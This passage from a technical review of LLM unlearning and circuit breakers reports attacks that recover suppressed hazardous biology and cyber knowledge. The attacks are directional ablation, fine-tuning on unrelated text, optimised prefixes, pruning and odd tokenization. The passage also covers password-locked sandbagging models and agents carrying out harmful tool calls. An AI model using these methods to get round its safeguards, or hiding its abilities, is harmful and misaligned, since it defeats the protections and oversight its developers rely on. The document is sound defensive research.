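where sᵢ·u is the change along the target direction and rᵢ is the change in all other directions. Ablating u removes the middle term, along with whatever small part of wᵢ pointed along u. What remains is close to wᵢ + rᵢ. If rᵢ is small, the neuron works much as it did before, and RMU has only hidden its contribution. If rᵢ cancels most of wᵢ, the old contribution is gone, and removing u can't restore it. Training probably produces some rᵢ, because it also subtracts a little of the current activation, but the hypothesis needs rᵢ to be large, and Arditi and Chughtai's own checks didn't settle the matter.

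Łucki and colleagues were not testing this hypothesis, but two of their results bear on it. In the first, they looked for weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general ability, and set them to zero. Zeroing these weights, 0.9% of the RMU model's total, raised its biology accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%. Zeroing a weight stops it from writing the injected vector but also destroys anything left of its earlier function. If the zeroed weights include those that RMU edited, about 24 of the 34.5 points lost to RMU didn't depend on the earlier function of those weights. The other ten may have depended on it, or the pruning may have been imprecise.

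The second result is stronger evidence against permanent damage. Ablating a separate direction at each layer fully restored accuracy in biology, and doing so only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the ones that RMU edits, was enough. Layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. In cybersecurity, the first ablation experiment had recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, but the layer-by-layer version raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, one point below the original model. A direction estimated separately at each layer is the average of everything that RMU changed there, so it may include part of rᵢ as well as u. On this evidence, any damage to the neurons was small or easy to undo, at least for choosing the right letter on multiple-choice questions.

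### What came back, and for which methods

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues ran several recovery tests on three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the released RMU model. The second was the DPO model, which served as a baseline because safety training is known to obscure knowledge without eliminating it. They trained the third with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the right answers to hazardous questions while a retain loss protects other text. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

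| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery attempt | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Ablating one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

RMU does best on the logit lens, which only reads the activations, and worst in every test that changes the model or its input. Its score recovers further than that of the DPO model, which had only learned to refuse. This suggests that RMU hides knowledge from inspection better than safety training does but removes no more of it. The ablation also works without the original model. Łucki and colleagues brought biology accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.6% using only the RMU model and its activations on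 harmless text.

NPO resisted every active test better than the other two, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of the missing biology knowledge may reflect a general loss of ability. However, fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous-knowledge score of all three models, including NPO.

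Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker who can edit the model's weights and activations, whereas RMU's developers assumed one who can only query the model. The table is therefore better evidence about whether the knowledge is still in the model than about whether a defence needs to delete it.

### Why the new training data should be unrelated

If someone fine-tunes a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned new facts from the papers. Fine-tuning on unrelated text removes this ambiguity. If the model then answers virology questions, the facts must have come from its weights, because they were not in the text.

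The rise from 29.9% to 61.6% is about 400 more correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions. The ten examples that produced it came from the retain set, a collection of general biology papers that excludes the hazardous material. Ten such passages can't contain 400 specialised facts. But the passages are closer to the test than random text, so Łucki and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wikipedia articles. Doshi and Stickland also report that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the scores of RMU and LLMU models.

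Recovery this fast suggests that RMU's changes are easy to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this to the forget loss, whose gradient with respect to an activation h(t) is proportional to h(t) − c·u. Because h(t) lies mostly along the few directions in which the model's activations vary most, much of the gradient does too. Changes in those directions are easily reversed, presumably because later training on almost any text also acts on them. The paper proposes a variant of RMU that confines the gradient to the directions in which activations vary least. A simpler reason may be that the injected vector leaks into general biology text. If it does, the model predicts that text badly, and fine-tuning can improve the predictions most quickly by stopping the model from adding the vector.

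Deeb and Roger turned the idea of unrelated data into a stricter test, starting from a definition of removal. Take a question whose answer can't be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had been trained accordingly, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. A model that refuses to answer, or produces gibberish, can easily fail this condition.

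Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them into two groups. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on the first and test it on the second. In their main experiments, on Llama-3-8B, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. Their datasets included the years of historical events and a version of WMDP with questions that shared information removed. They unlearned with plain text and retrained with multiple-choice questions so that the test wouldn't depend on a single format.

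Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 0.88 for all three methods tested, including RMU, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. The ratio counts correct guesses, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered. For example, if the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model scores 57%, the ratio is 0.88, but the unlearned model has still recovered 32 of the 40 points above chance, or 80%. They also warn that facts added by later fine-tuning can be easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, so tests on invented facts may make a method look more robust than it is.

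### When a recovery test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some recovery tests teach the model new information and then count it as knowledge the model already had. In one experiment, they used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU dataset of invented authors existed, so it couldn't have known anything about those authors. They fine-tuned it on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The model had probably learned patterns in how the questions were written, such as the wording of wrong options, and a recovery test would have counted the improvement as recovered knowledge.

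They also object to optimised prefixes, which Łucki and colleagues had used to raise RMU's accuracy to 53.9%, because a prefix could in principle contain the answers itself. Specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A prefix of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits.

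This calculation gives the prefix's capacity, not what it contains. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on six questions, whose correct options amount to 12 bits, without access to the answers to the rest. By the same calculation, a single ablation direction of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 65,536 bits, but nobody supposes that averaging activations stores the answers in it.

A second experiment gives the objection more support. Feng and colleagues overtrained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test, optimised a prefix against that model using seven questions, and then gave the prefix to the original model, which had never trained on the answers. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried over some knowledge from the overtrained model, or it may have helped a weak model use what it already knew. In either case, a 14-point rise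 from a prefix doesn't by itself show that unlearning had hidden anything.

The objection weakens some results in the table much more than others. It applies most to the optimised prefix. It also applies to the 62.4% from fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, because those examples cover the hazardous subject directly, even if five passages can't supply hundreds of facts. Feng and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to retain-set examples. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples gave 61.6%, which the objection doesn't explain as easily. For RMU, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on passages of text, so the model couldn't have learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions from them. For NPO and DPO they did use multiple-choice questions, and part of those gains might come from the format. Ablation and pruning don't train the model, and neither method involves choosing edits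 by how many WMDP answers they produce.

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to meet this kind of objection, but they did not fully rule it out. They retrained on hundreds of multiple-choice questions, and any gain from learning the question format would raise the accuracy of the unlearned model as well as the original. Their test is valid only if retraining on the first group of facts does not help a model answer questions about a second group it never learned. This is easy to check for randomly generated birthdays, which they also used, but hard for biology, since any capable model has read some.

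Feng and colleagues also object to how multiple-choice answers are scored. An answer can be scored by the letter the model rates most probable, or by whether the model produces the text of the right answer. With the optimised prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% by letter but 26.3%, about chance, when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning also restored letter scores more fully than text scores, especially for NPO. In a further test of how easily a prompt could draw out the right answer in free text, RMU did better than the original model and NPO did worse, which differs from the ranking in the table. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve methods and raises the opposite concern, that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked because it doesn't measure what the model writes. Both problems can occur, because a model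 may pick the right letter and write nonsense, or pick the wrong letter and write something useful.

### An ability that survives every test

The recovery tests work less well on RR, and a test from August 2026 shows how to interpret their failure. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* uses password-locked models, whose ability researchers can check at any time by supplying the password. It measures recovery as a share of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, so 0% means no change, 100% means full recovery, and a negative figure means the model got worse.

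Their method, grafting, sets an activation's component along one direction to its value when the password is present. Directional ablation is the special case in which that value is zero. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. The researchers then trained a locked model with RR, and grafting recovered −11%, compared with 99% without RR. Fine-tuning, which had unlocked every model trained without RR, recovered at most 19%. A more complex edit recovered nothing, even though it closely reproduced the unlocked activations. The researchers think the added RR weights reroute the activations again in layers after the edit.

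The password still unlocked the ability, even though these results alone would suggest it was gone. Removing the RR weights brought back the ordinary lock. Other circuit-broken models may have lost more, but the experiment shows that ablation, fine-tuning and several other methods together can fail to recover an intact ability.

A successful recovery with unrelated data is evidence that the knowledge was in the weights. A failed one could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the method didn't undo whatever was blocking it. Deeb and Roger define a good unlearning method by its performance against the best possible attack, and nobody can try every attack. Small choices in the test can also decide the outcome. When Łucki and colleagues used a different estimate of the RMU direction, the main axis of variation in the activations, ablating it gave 53.7% accuracy on questions in the model's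 chat format but only 34.1% on the same questions without that format. Someone who ran only the second test would have concluded that RMU had removed nearly everything. Some methods also aim to make fine-tuning slow, and a model trained that way would relearn slowly whether or not it had forgotten anything.

The researchers also applied grafting to a circuit-broken, password-locked model that another group had released. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored the answer letter, and 94% to 99% when the model generated its answer. But much of the generated text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Correct letters are good evidence that the model still holds the knowledge, provided the model didn't learn it from the test, but someone trying to misuse the model would need coherent text.

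## The case that interrupting harmful processing is enough

A company that serves a language model to the public wants it to give no useful help with weapons or fraud. The company has little reason to care whether the weights still hold hazardous facts if no user can get them out. On this view, a misuse defence doesn't have to pass recovery tests that edit or retrain the model. It only has to disrupt the model's processing whenever the model starts to produce something harmful.

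### Many attacks, one process

Zou and colleagues distinguish a model's hazards (its ability to produce harmful outputs) from its vulnerabilities (the weaknesses that particular attacks exploit) and its exposure to attack. Adversarial training repairs vulnerabilities by training the model against known attacks, and input filters reduce exposure. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breakers remove the hazards.

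Proponents argue that an attacker can word a request in countless ways, but a model that ends up writing bomb instructions must pass through internal states that produce them. Those states depend on what the model is writing, however the request was worded. A developer therefore needs only good coverage of the outputs the model should never produce, and doesn't have to anticipate every harmful prompt.

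The best evidence for this is a 2024 comparison with a version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained against GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for text that defeats its refusals. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against this model and 11.2% against Mistral with circuit breakers, so adversarial training worked better against the attack used in training. But prompts first developed against another model succeeded 68.7% of the time against the adversarially trained model and 17.5% against the one with circuit breakers. Over all ten conditions, the averages were 31.7% and 9.8%. The model with circuit breakers also scored higher on MT-Bench, at 7.53 compared with 6.00. The adversarially trained model had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the two models may differ in more than their defences.

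Another experiment in the same paper limits the claim. Zou and colleagues split their harmful training data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its protection in other categories depended on how close they were to its training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Harmful output therefore probably comes from many partly overlapping processes. A developer using circuit breakers can ignore how attackers will phrase their requests, but still has to anticipate the kinds of harm they will ask for.

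The other half of the argument concerns length. An image classifier gives its answer in one step, so an attacker has to fool it once. A language model writes an answer token by token, and the attacker's influence has to survive every step. Suppose a circuit breaker has a 2% chance of firing at each token of a harmful answer, independently of the others. The chance that the answer is still intact after k tokens is

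(1 − 0.02)^k

which is 36% for 50 tokens and about 2% for 200. Even a weak trigger would stop most long answers.

However, assuming independence between tokens is generous to the breaker, because an attack that keeps the activations away from the trigger at one token will probably do so at the next. In that case, 200 chances to fire may be worth little more than one. By the same arithmetic, a breaker that misfired on one harmless token in 10,000 would spoil about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

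### Refusal, interference and a stricter standard

The RMU developer who suggested the name "circuit breaking" also told Arditi and Chughtai that the original work was designed against a different attacker, a customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's API. The customer uploads training data but never sees the weights, and the company can apply RMU after the fine-tuning and before it serves the model. The original tests covered only probes and GCG because they were designed with this customer in mind, who can't subtract a vector from the activations.

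Arditi answered that he personally thinks of refusal as an implicit classifier in front of the model. A jailbreak flips the classifier's output, which gives the attacker access to the ability behind it. He sees unlearning and circuit breaking as interfering with the ability itself, so an attacker gains nothing by getting past the classifier.

His own experiment makes it hard to take the contrast literally. If subtracting a vector restores much of an RMU model's score, the ability is still there, and the mechanism that controls when the vector is added works like a classifier too. Only a difference in timing remains. Refusal training mostly affects how a model begins its reply, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The rerouting loss also covers the text of harmful answers, so a circuit breaker can act after refusal has failed. This fits the 2024 results of Zou and colleagues,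 in which Llama-3's refusals usually failed once the attacker had written the start of the reply, while circuit breakers usually still worked.

Łucki and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which unlearning has failed if there is any way to recover significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that carries little or no information about the unlearned subject. This standard excludes some defences that work well. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, which filters prompts before they reach the model, outperformed the unlearning methods they studied, but they set it aside because it doesn't change the model's weights. Someone who cares only about misuse of a hosted model would have no reason to exclude it.

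Part of the stricter standard also applies to interruption, because recovery "without changing the weights" includes attacks that work entirely through the input, which anyone with an account can send. The optimised prefix that raised the RMU model's biology score well above chance was one such attack. Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights to find it, and API customers don't have those. But a customer could find a prefix on a similar open model and try it on the hosted one, so keeping the weights private makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

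### Removal and suppression as separate goals

The dispute is partly about which goal to pursue. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from a model's weights from suppressing particular content in its outputs. The surest way to remove that influence is to train a new model without the data. Most methods that adjust an already trained generative model suppress outputs instead, and by this classification so do RMU and circuit breakers.

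Removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that its outputs are suppressed, and suppressing outputs doesn't guarantee removal. Suppression can leave the information in the weights, and a model retrained without some material may still produce something like it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which could still draw Mickey Mouse recognisably because some of the pictures were personal photographs that showed him. Similarly, a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum. A user can also put the removed information into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues conclude that in many cases people actually seem to want suppression.

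Whether interrupting harmful processing is enough depends on why someone wants the information gone. If a law gives a person the right to have their data deleted, hiding the data from users may not satisfy it. A defence against misuse doesn't have to delete the information, so it can be judged by what users can obtain.

For some harms there is also nothing specific to remove. Zou and colleagues, for example, tested a request for a message threatening someone into not voting. Any model that can write a letter can write that message, so removing that ability would mean removing its ability to write. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small subset of its training documents, from propensities such as toxicity. They suspect that filtering the training data works for precise knowledge but not for propensities.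 In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

### What happens when the knowledge was never there

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breakers with models that had never learned much of the hazardous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology papers. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also trained circuit breakers into an unfiltered model, using adapters at six layers, and tested a variant that added latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's activations during training.

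Without tampering, circuit breakers and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breakers did slightly better when the model chose among four options, while filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, bringing accuracy down to chance. Both had little effect on general ability. A company that looked only at these scores would have no strong reason to prefer either.

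The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breakers ineffective but left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged. Like the recovery of RMU models trained on unrelated text, this supports the detection account.

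The order reversed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and in one version of the test gave the model the abstract along with the question. The filtered models answered well, because filtering had limited what they knew but not their ability to read and reason about biology. Filtered models with circuit breakers added did not, because circuit breakers limited what they could do with biological text from any source, including the prompt. No model resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

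How much the open-book result matters depends on whether users need the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the paper with a search tool can read it directly, so the model adds little. But Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and can't follow it. A model that explained the difficult parts would make the molecule easier to produce, even if it had learned nothing about it in training. Interruption could stop this kind of help even where removing the recipe from the training data could not.

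The comparison tested small models without instruction tuning, and only on questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show whether circuit breakers would prevent a useful explanation in conversation.

### When interruption suffices

Let k be the token at which an answer first becomes useful to the attacker, and let τ be the onset of corruption. An attempt yields nothing useful if

τ ≤ k

Interruption is a sufficient defence if it works on nearly every harmful answer an attacker can provoke and the company can keep the mechanism switched on.

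The attacker must have no way to change the weights or activations, because either kind of access can stop the corruption from starting. The developer therefore has to keep the weights private. The result on Wikipedia text implies that nobody else should train the model after the developer installs the circuit breaker, even customers with no bad intentions. Keeping the weights private is not enough if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model and doesn't repeat the circuit-breaker training afterwards.

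How early the interruption has to begin depends on the request. A long synthesis procedure might be useless to a novice without its final steps, so an interruption halfway through could be soon enough. If someone needs only the name of a reagent or one line of code, the interruption may have to begin within the first few tokens of the reply. A benchmark judge's verdict that a reply failed is therefore an imperfect guide, since the reply may have turned to gibberish only after giving the useful part. Evaluations also have to measure how much readable text the model produces before the interruption begins.

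The trigger also has to work throughout a conversation. An attacker can approach a subject gradually, ask for parts of an answer in separate messages, and combine partial answers from several attempts. Each message may be harmless on its own, and by the time the harmful part arrives, the context may look little like the short requests and answers in the training data. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so their low attack success rates don't show that the trigger works across many turns.

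Users have to be able to tolerate how often the method interrupts ordinary requests. With circuit breakers, Llama-3 failed to answer 6.2% of a sample of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the model would fail to answer about 40 more ordinary requests for each harmful one it received. A company might accept that for a model that could help with a pandemic pathogen, but probably not to prevent rude jokes. A developer can limit the circuit breaker to the most serious harms, but it then won't protect against the others.

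All of these conditions assume that the text itself is harmful. Zou and colleagues say their method targets content a model should never produce. Bogen and colleagues consider a user who lacks one piece of information, such as the details of a chemical reaction, that is innocuous by itself but completes a dangerous plan. A circuit breaker that fired on that reaction would also fire on ordinary chemistry homework. Removing the knowledge from the model would have the same problem, because students need it too.

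### A hosted chatbot

A chatbot on the company's own servers comes closest to meeting the conditions. Users see only text, and the company can combine a circuit breaker with output filters and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get harmful answers. It can also apply the defence after the customer's fine-tuning, as RMU's developer described. Representation rerouting needs so little compute that the company could plausibly repeat it for every customer with a model the size of Llama-3-8B, though larger models would need more. If a pharmaceutical company had fine-tuned its model on virology, the defence might remove what the model had learned.

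The company could let trusted customers, such as vetted biologists, use a copy of the model without the weights that representation rerouting adds, since those weights can be kept separate from the original model. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of filtered models access to a database of dual-use knowledge that the model itself lacks. This works only because filtering leaves the model able to use information it is given.

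Repeated attempts make a hosted model more vulnerable than its average attack success rate suggests. For Llama-3 with circuit breakers, that average was 3.8%. If each attempt at a harmful request independently had that chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 54% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because 3.8% is the share of requests that succeeded, and many of the others might fail every time. It could also be higher if the attacker learned from each failure. Account limits and monitoring help because they reduce the number of attempts, which a circuit breaker can't do.

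Removing the knowledge would still have value for a hosted model. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe can argue either that it lacks a dangerous ability or that the safeguards around that ability hold. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that treats resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that the ability is missing. Circuit breakers support only the argument about safeguards, which the developer has to revisit whenever someone finds a new attack.

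### An open-weight release

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can edit them, so the main condition fails immediately. Łucki and colleagues call RMU's injected noise inadequate for open models, and Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on the forget set could restore the hazardous knowledge. The Wikipedia result suggests that the protection may fail even without an attacker. A firm that adapts the model to its own documents could disable the circuit breaker without noticing and then offer the unprotected model to the public.

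Other safeguards are also harder to keep in place. Bogen and colleagues observe that an open-weight model can't enforce filters around itself, so each developer who builds on it has to add them. A circuit breaker comes with the download and still protects the unmodified model against people who know only how to write prompts. It gives little protection against anyone willing to run a short training job.

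Filtering the training data is the better defence here, but it has limits. The 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute. An attacker has to find and supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks, but can attack a circuit breaker by training on an encyclopedia.

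### An agent that calls tools

When Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 as an agent in 2024, it carried out 58 of the 100 harmful requests when it could choose whether to call a function. An instruction to behave safely reduced this to 29, and circuit breakers reduced it to 8. When the researchers forced the model to begin with a function call, the instruction hardly helped. The model carried out 78 requests with the instruction and 14 with circuit breakers. The researchers expect the same approach to work against dishonesty or power-seeking if the developer changes the training data, but they didn't test this.

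Timing matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the useful part of a harmful tool call can be one line. Once the software has run that line, a later breakdown doesn't undo the payment or the email. An agent that starts producing gibberish halfway through a task may also leave files half-changed. The surrounding software therefore has to recognise the corruption and stop the agent before its next action. Zou and colleagues suggested monitoring activations for this purpose in chatbots, and agents need this monitoring more than chatbots do.

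Agents also read a lot of text that their users didn't write. Hazardous instructions can arrive through a search, which favours circuit breakers over filtering. But a security agent has to read malicious code to find it, and a circuit breaker that fires on the topic would stop it from working. Someone might even disable an agent by placing such text where the agent would read it.

Many harmful actions look exactly like permitted ones. Deleting a database or transferring money may be a legitimate request from the user or a serious attack, and the function call can be identical in both cases. A circuit breaker can separate them only if the activations carry information about who authorised the action, and neither the training data nor the tests of 2024 were designed to establish that. In one test request, for example, the agent had to send a woman a false message that she had won a lottery,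 so the harm was visible in the text of the email.

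## What sets off the corruption, particular words or meaning

The protection that RMU and circuit breakers give can be no more precise than the feature of the text that sets it off. It could be a surface trigger, which follows familiar sequences of tokens, such as the word "virulence", whatever the passage is about. It could also be a semantic trigger, which follows the topic of the text or the intent behind it, however the writer words it. On most text the two have the same effect, but they differ in the middle rows of this table:

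| Text | Surface trigger | Semantic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous question in the usual vocabulary | corrupted | corrupted |
| The same question in unfamiliar wording | normal | corrupted |
| Harmless sentence containing hazardous vocabulary | corrupted | normal |
| Harmless text in ordinary vocabulary | normal | normal |

Most WMDP questions belong in the top row and most general-knowledge questions in the bottom one, so a low WMDP score and a high MMLU score are possible whether words or meaning trigger the corruption. The other two rows are hard to test cleanly. Rewording a virology question tends to change its meaning slightly and rarely removes every word related to viruses.

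The meanings of single words could also trigger the corruption, regardless of how the sentence uses them. In that case, "virus", "pathogen" and "infectious" would all have the same effect. Replacing a term with a synonym wouldn't avoid the trigger, and a harmless sentence containing one of the words would still set it off.

### A single word in an RMU model

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and the original model the same multiple-choice question about what might happen if a virulence factor, a trait that helps a microbe cause disease, passed from one microbe to another. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activations of different tokens in the prompt. At layer 7, the last layer that RMU edits, the RMU model's activations split into two groups at position 23, which holds "vir", the first piece of "virulence". The tokens before it were moderately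 similar to one another and very different from the later ones. From position 23 onward, the similarity between tokens was above 0.8, except for a few chat-formatting tokens at the end. The original model's activations did not split this way.

Łucki and colleagues compare the pattern to a step function, which is 0 up to some point and 1 after it. In the idealised formula for RMU, the gate g would be near 0 for the first 22 tokens and near 1 for all later tokens, including words like "from" and "another".

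The figure of 0.8 also gives a rough idea of how large the injected vector is. Suppose two tokens have original activations of length ℓ at right angles to each other, and the model adds to both the same vector, of length v and at right angles to each. Their cosine similarity becomes

v² / (v² + ℓ²)

which exceeds 0.8 only if v is more than twice ℓ. Real activations aren't perpendicular to start with, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower. By layer 20 the similarity had fallen to about 0.3, because the later layers transform all the activations considerably.

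RMU's forget loss makes this persistence likely because it covers every token of a virology paper, and most of those tokens are ordinary words. Suppose 25 of a passage's 500 tokens are specialist terms. A gate that opened only at those terms would leave about 95% of the forget loss in place, while one that opened at the first specialist term, say the tenth token, and stayed open would leave less than 2%. The retain loss penalises an open gate on the same ordinary words in a Wikipedia article, so the gate has to depend on earlier text. Attention makes this possible by carrying information about "vir" forward to every later token.

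At position 23 the model has processed "vir" but not the rest of the word or the question, so the trigger can't have depended on the question's full meaning. The word "dangerous", earlier in the same sentence, caused no such break, which suggests that the model was responding to the vocabulary of disease and not to words of warning. But this was one prompt. "Vir" also begins ordinary words such as "virtue", and the preceding words may have helped to mark it as the start of a medical term. Testing "vir" in a sentence about another subject would show how much the context contributed.

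Łucki and colleagues also compared activations over many texts. Activations from WMDP questions and from Wikipedia formed two almost separate clusters. This confirms that the WMDP questions set off the corruption and the Wikipedia texts don't. But the two collections differ in subject, vocabulary and format, so the clusters don't show which of these differences matters.

### Keywords, rewording and unusual tokens

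In informal conversations, Łucki and colleagues found the RMU model fully capable on harmless subjects, but it broke down when they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, and again when they tried "viruses" and "pathogens". They concluded that the model is very sensitive to keywords. However, all of these questions were about infection, so a model that responded to the topic would have failed on them too. Several different words had the same effect, which counts against a trigger tied to one particular string. The test also shows that a harmless purpose doesn't prevent the corruption.

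When Łucki and colleagues paraphrased questions to avoid keywords or translated them into less common languages, on the other hand, the model's responses did not improve significantly. They report no scores for these attempts, but in 2025 Jang and colleagues tested RMU with rephrased and translated WMDP questions and reached the same conclusion. Translation should have avoided a trigger made of English token sequences, so these failures suggest that meaning triggers the corruption. They are weak evidence, because a model with seven billion parameters may simply answer badly in a language it has rarely seen, and it is hard to ask about a disease without any medical words.

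Doshi and Stickland tried about forty variations in 2024, including rewordings, translations into eleven languages and worked examples from unrelated subjects. They report increases of more than tenfold only for models trained with the other method, LLMU. RMU's scores at most roughly tripled. The table gives the RMU results on WMDP, with the most successful variation in each case. Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong, so these scores can fall well below the 25% expected from guessing.

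| Model and subject | Original model | RMU, plain → best variation | RMU, answered questions only, plain → best variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 → 29.3 | 39.1 → 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 → 21.3 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 42.0 | 10.6 → 24.1 | 39.8 → 37.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 → 16.4 | 33.6 → 27.4 |

The gains in overall accuracy came only from answering more questions. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions gives the share of questions that the model answered. For Zephyr-7B on biology, this share rose from about 37% to about 91%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell by seven points. The corruption may have eased enough for the model to name an answer letter, but the model didn't regain much of its knowledge. The gains are also for the best of forty variations, so a typical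 variation would gain less.

In two of the four cases, the best variation was a set of worked examples in mathematics or law. These examples leave the hazardous question unchanged, so they can't show which of its features sets off the corruption. They probably helped by showing the model that it should reply with a letter. Doshi and Stickland also tested the keyword hypothesis directly by replacing technical terms, which they expected to stop the model from answering, with simpler words. This was the best variation for Llama-3-8B on cybersecurity, where accuracy reached 16.4%, but not in the other three cases. They conclude that unlearning teaches the model a filter that simple prompts can get past. Their retraining results are good evidence for the filter, but for RMU their prompts recovered little knowledge.

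When Łucki and colleagues made the tokenizer split key words in uncommon ways, the RMU model's biology accuracy rose to within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. Random alterations hadn't changed the score significantly, so the effect depended on which words were altered. The model could answer many more of the altered questions correctly only if they had kept their meaning, so a trigger that followed meaning alone should still have fired.

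Two facts weaken this conclusion. Łucki and colleagues chose the alterations with access to the model's activations, and such a search can also mislead a classifier that responds to meaning, much as a few altered pixels can mislead an image classifier. The altered questions also drew more knowledge out of the NPO and DPO models, although neither method trains a model to inject a vector, so part of the effect may have nothing to do with RMU. Still, Łucki and colleagues designed the alterations on Zephyr-7B, and they also worked on a larger model with RMU, Mixtral-8x7B, where accuracy improved by up to 29%.

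A word-level trigger fits these results better than either pure hypothesis. It would explain why several related words have the same effect and why one piece of one word was enough. A paraphrase that still mentions disease would set off such a trigger, but splitting a word in an unfamiliar way would avoid it if the layers that RMU edits can't yet recombine the pieces.

### Why early layers favour a surface trigger

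Łucki and colleagues suspected from the start that RMU depends on surface features because it edits early layers, and they cite earlier research which found that the lower layers of a transformer encode mostly surface information. By layer 7, where RMU adds its vector, attention has brought in information from other tokens only a few times. That is enough to join the pieces of a common word and take in its neighbours, but probably not enough to work out what a long question asks, since the logit lens can't decode the model's answer until about layer 19. An unusually split word may become recognisable only in later layers.

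A developer could apply RMU at later layers, where the activations hold more of the text's meaning, but Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU works less well there. The earlier layers, where it works better, are therefore poorly suited to a trigger based on meaning.

Early layers hold some information about topic. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a blog post based on an undergraduate thesis, analyzes the features behind RMU's injected vector. It has a single author, was not peer reviewed, and covers only one small model, Gemma-2-2B. The author estimated the injected direction once from biology questions and once from cybersecurity questions, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. Ablating their average recovered 74.2% of the lost accuracy in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. Ablating a random direction at right angles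 to the average recovered almost nothing.

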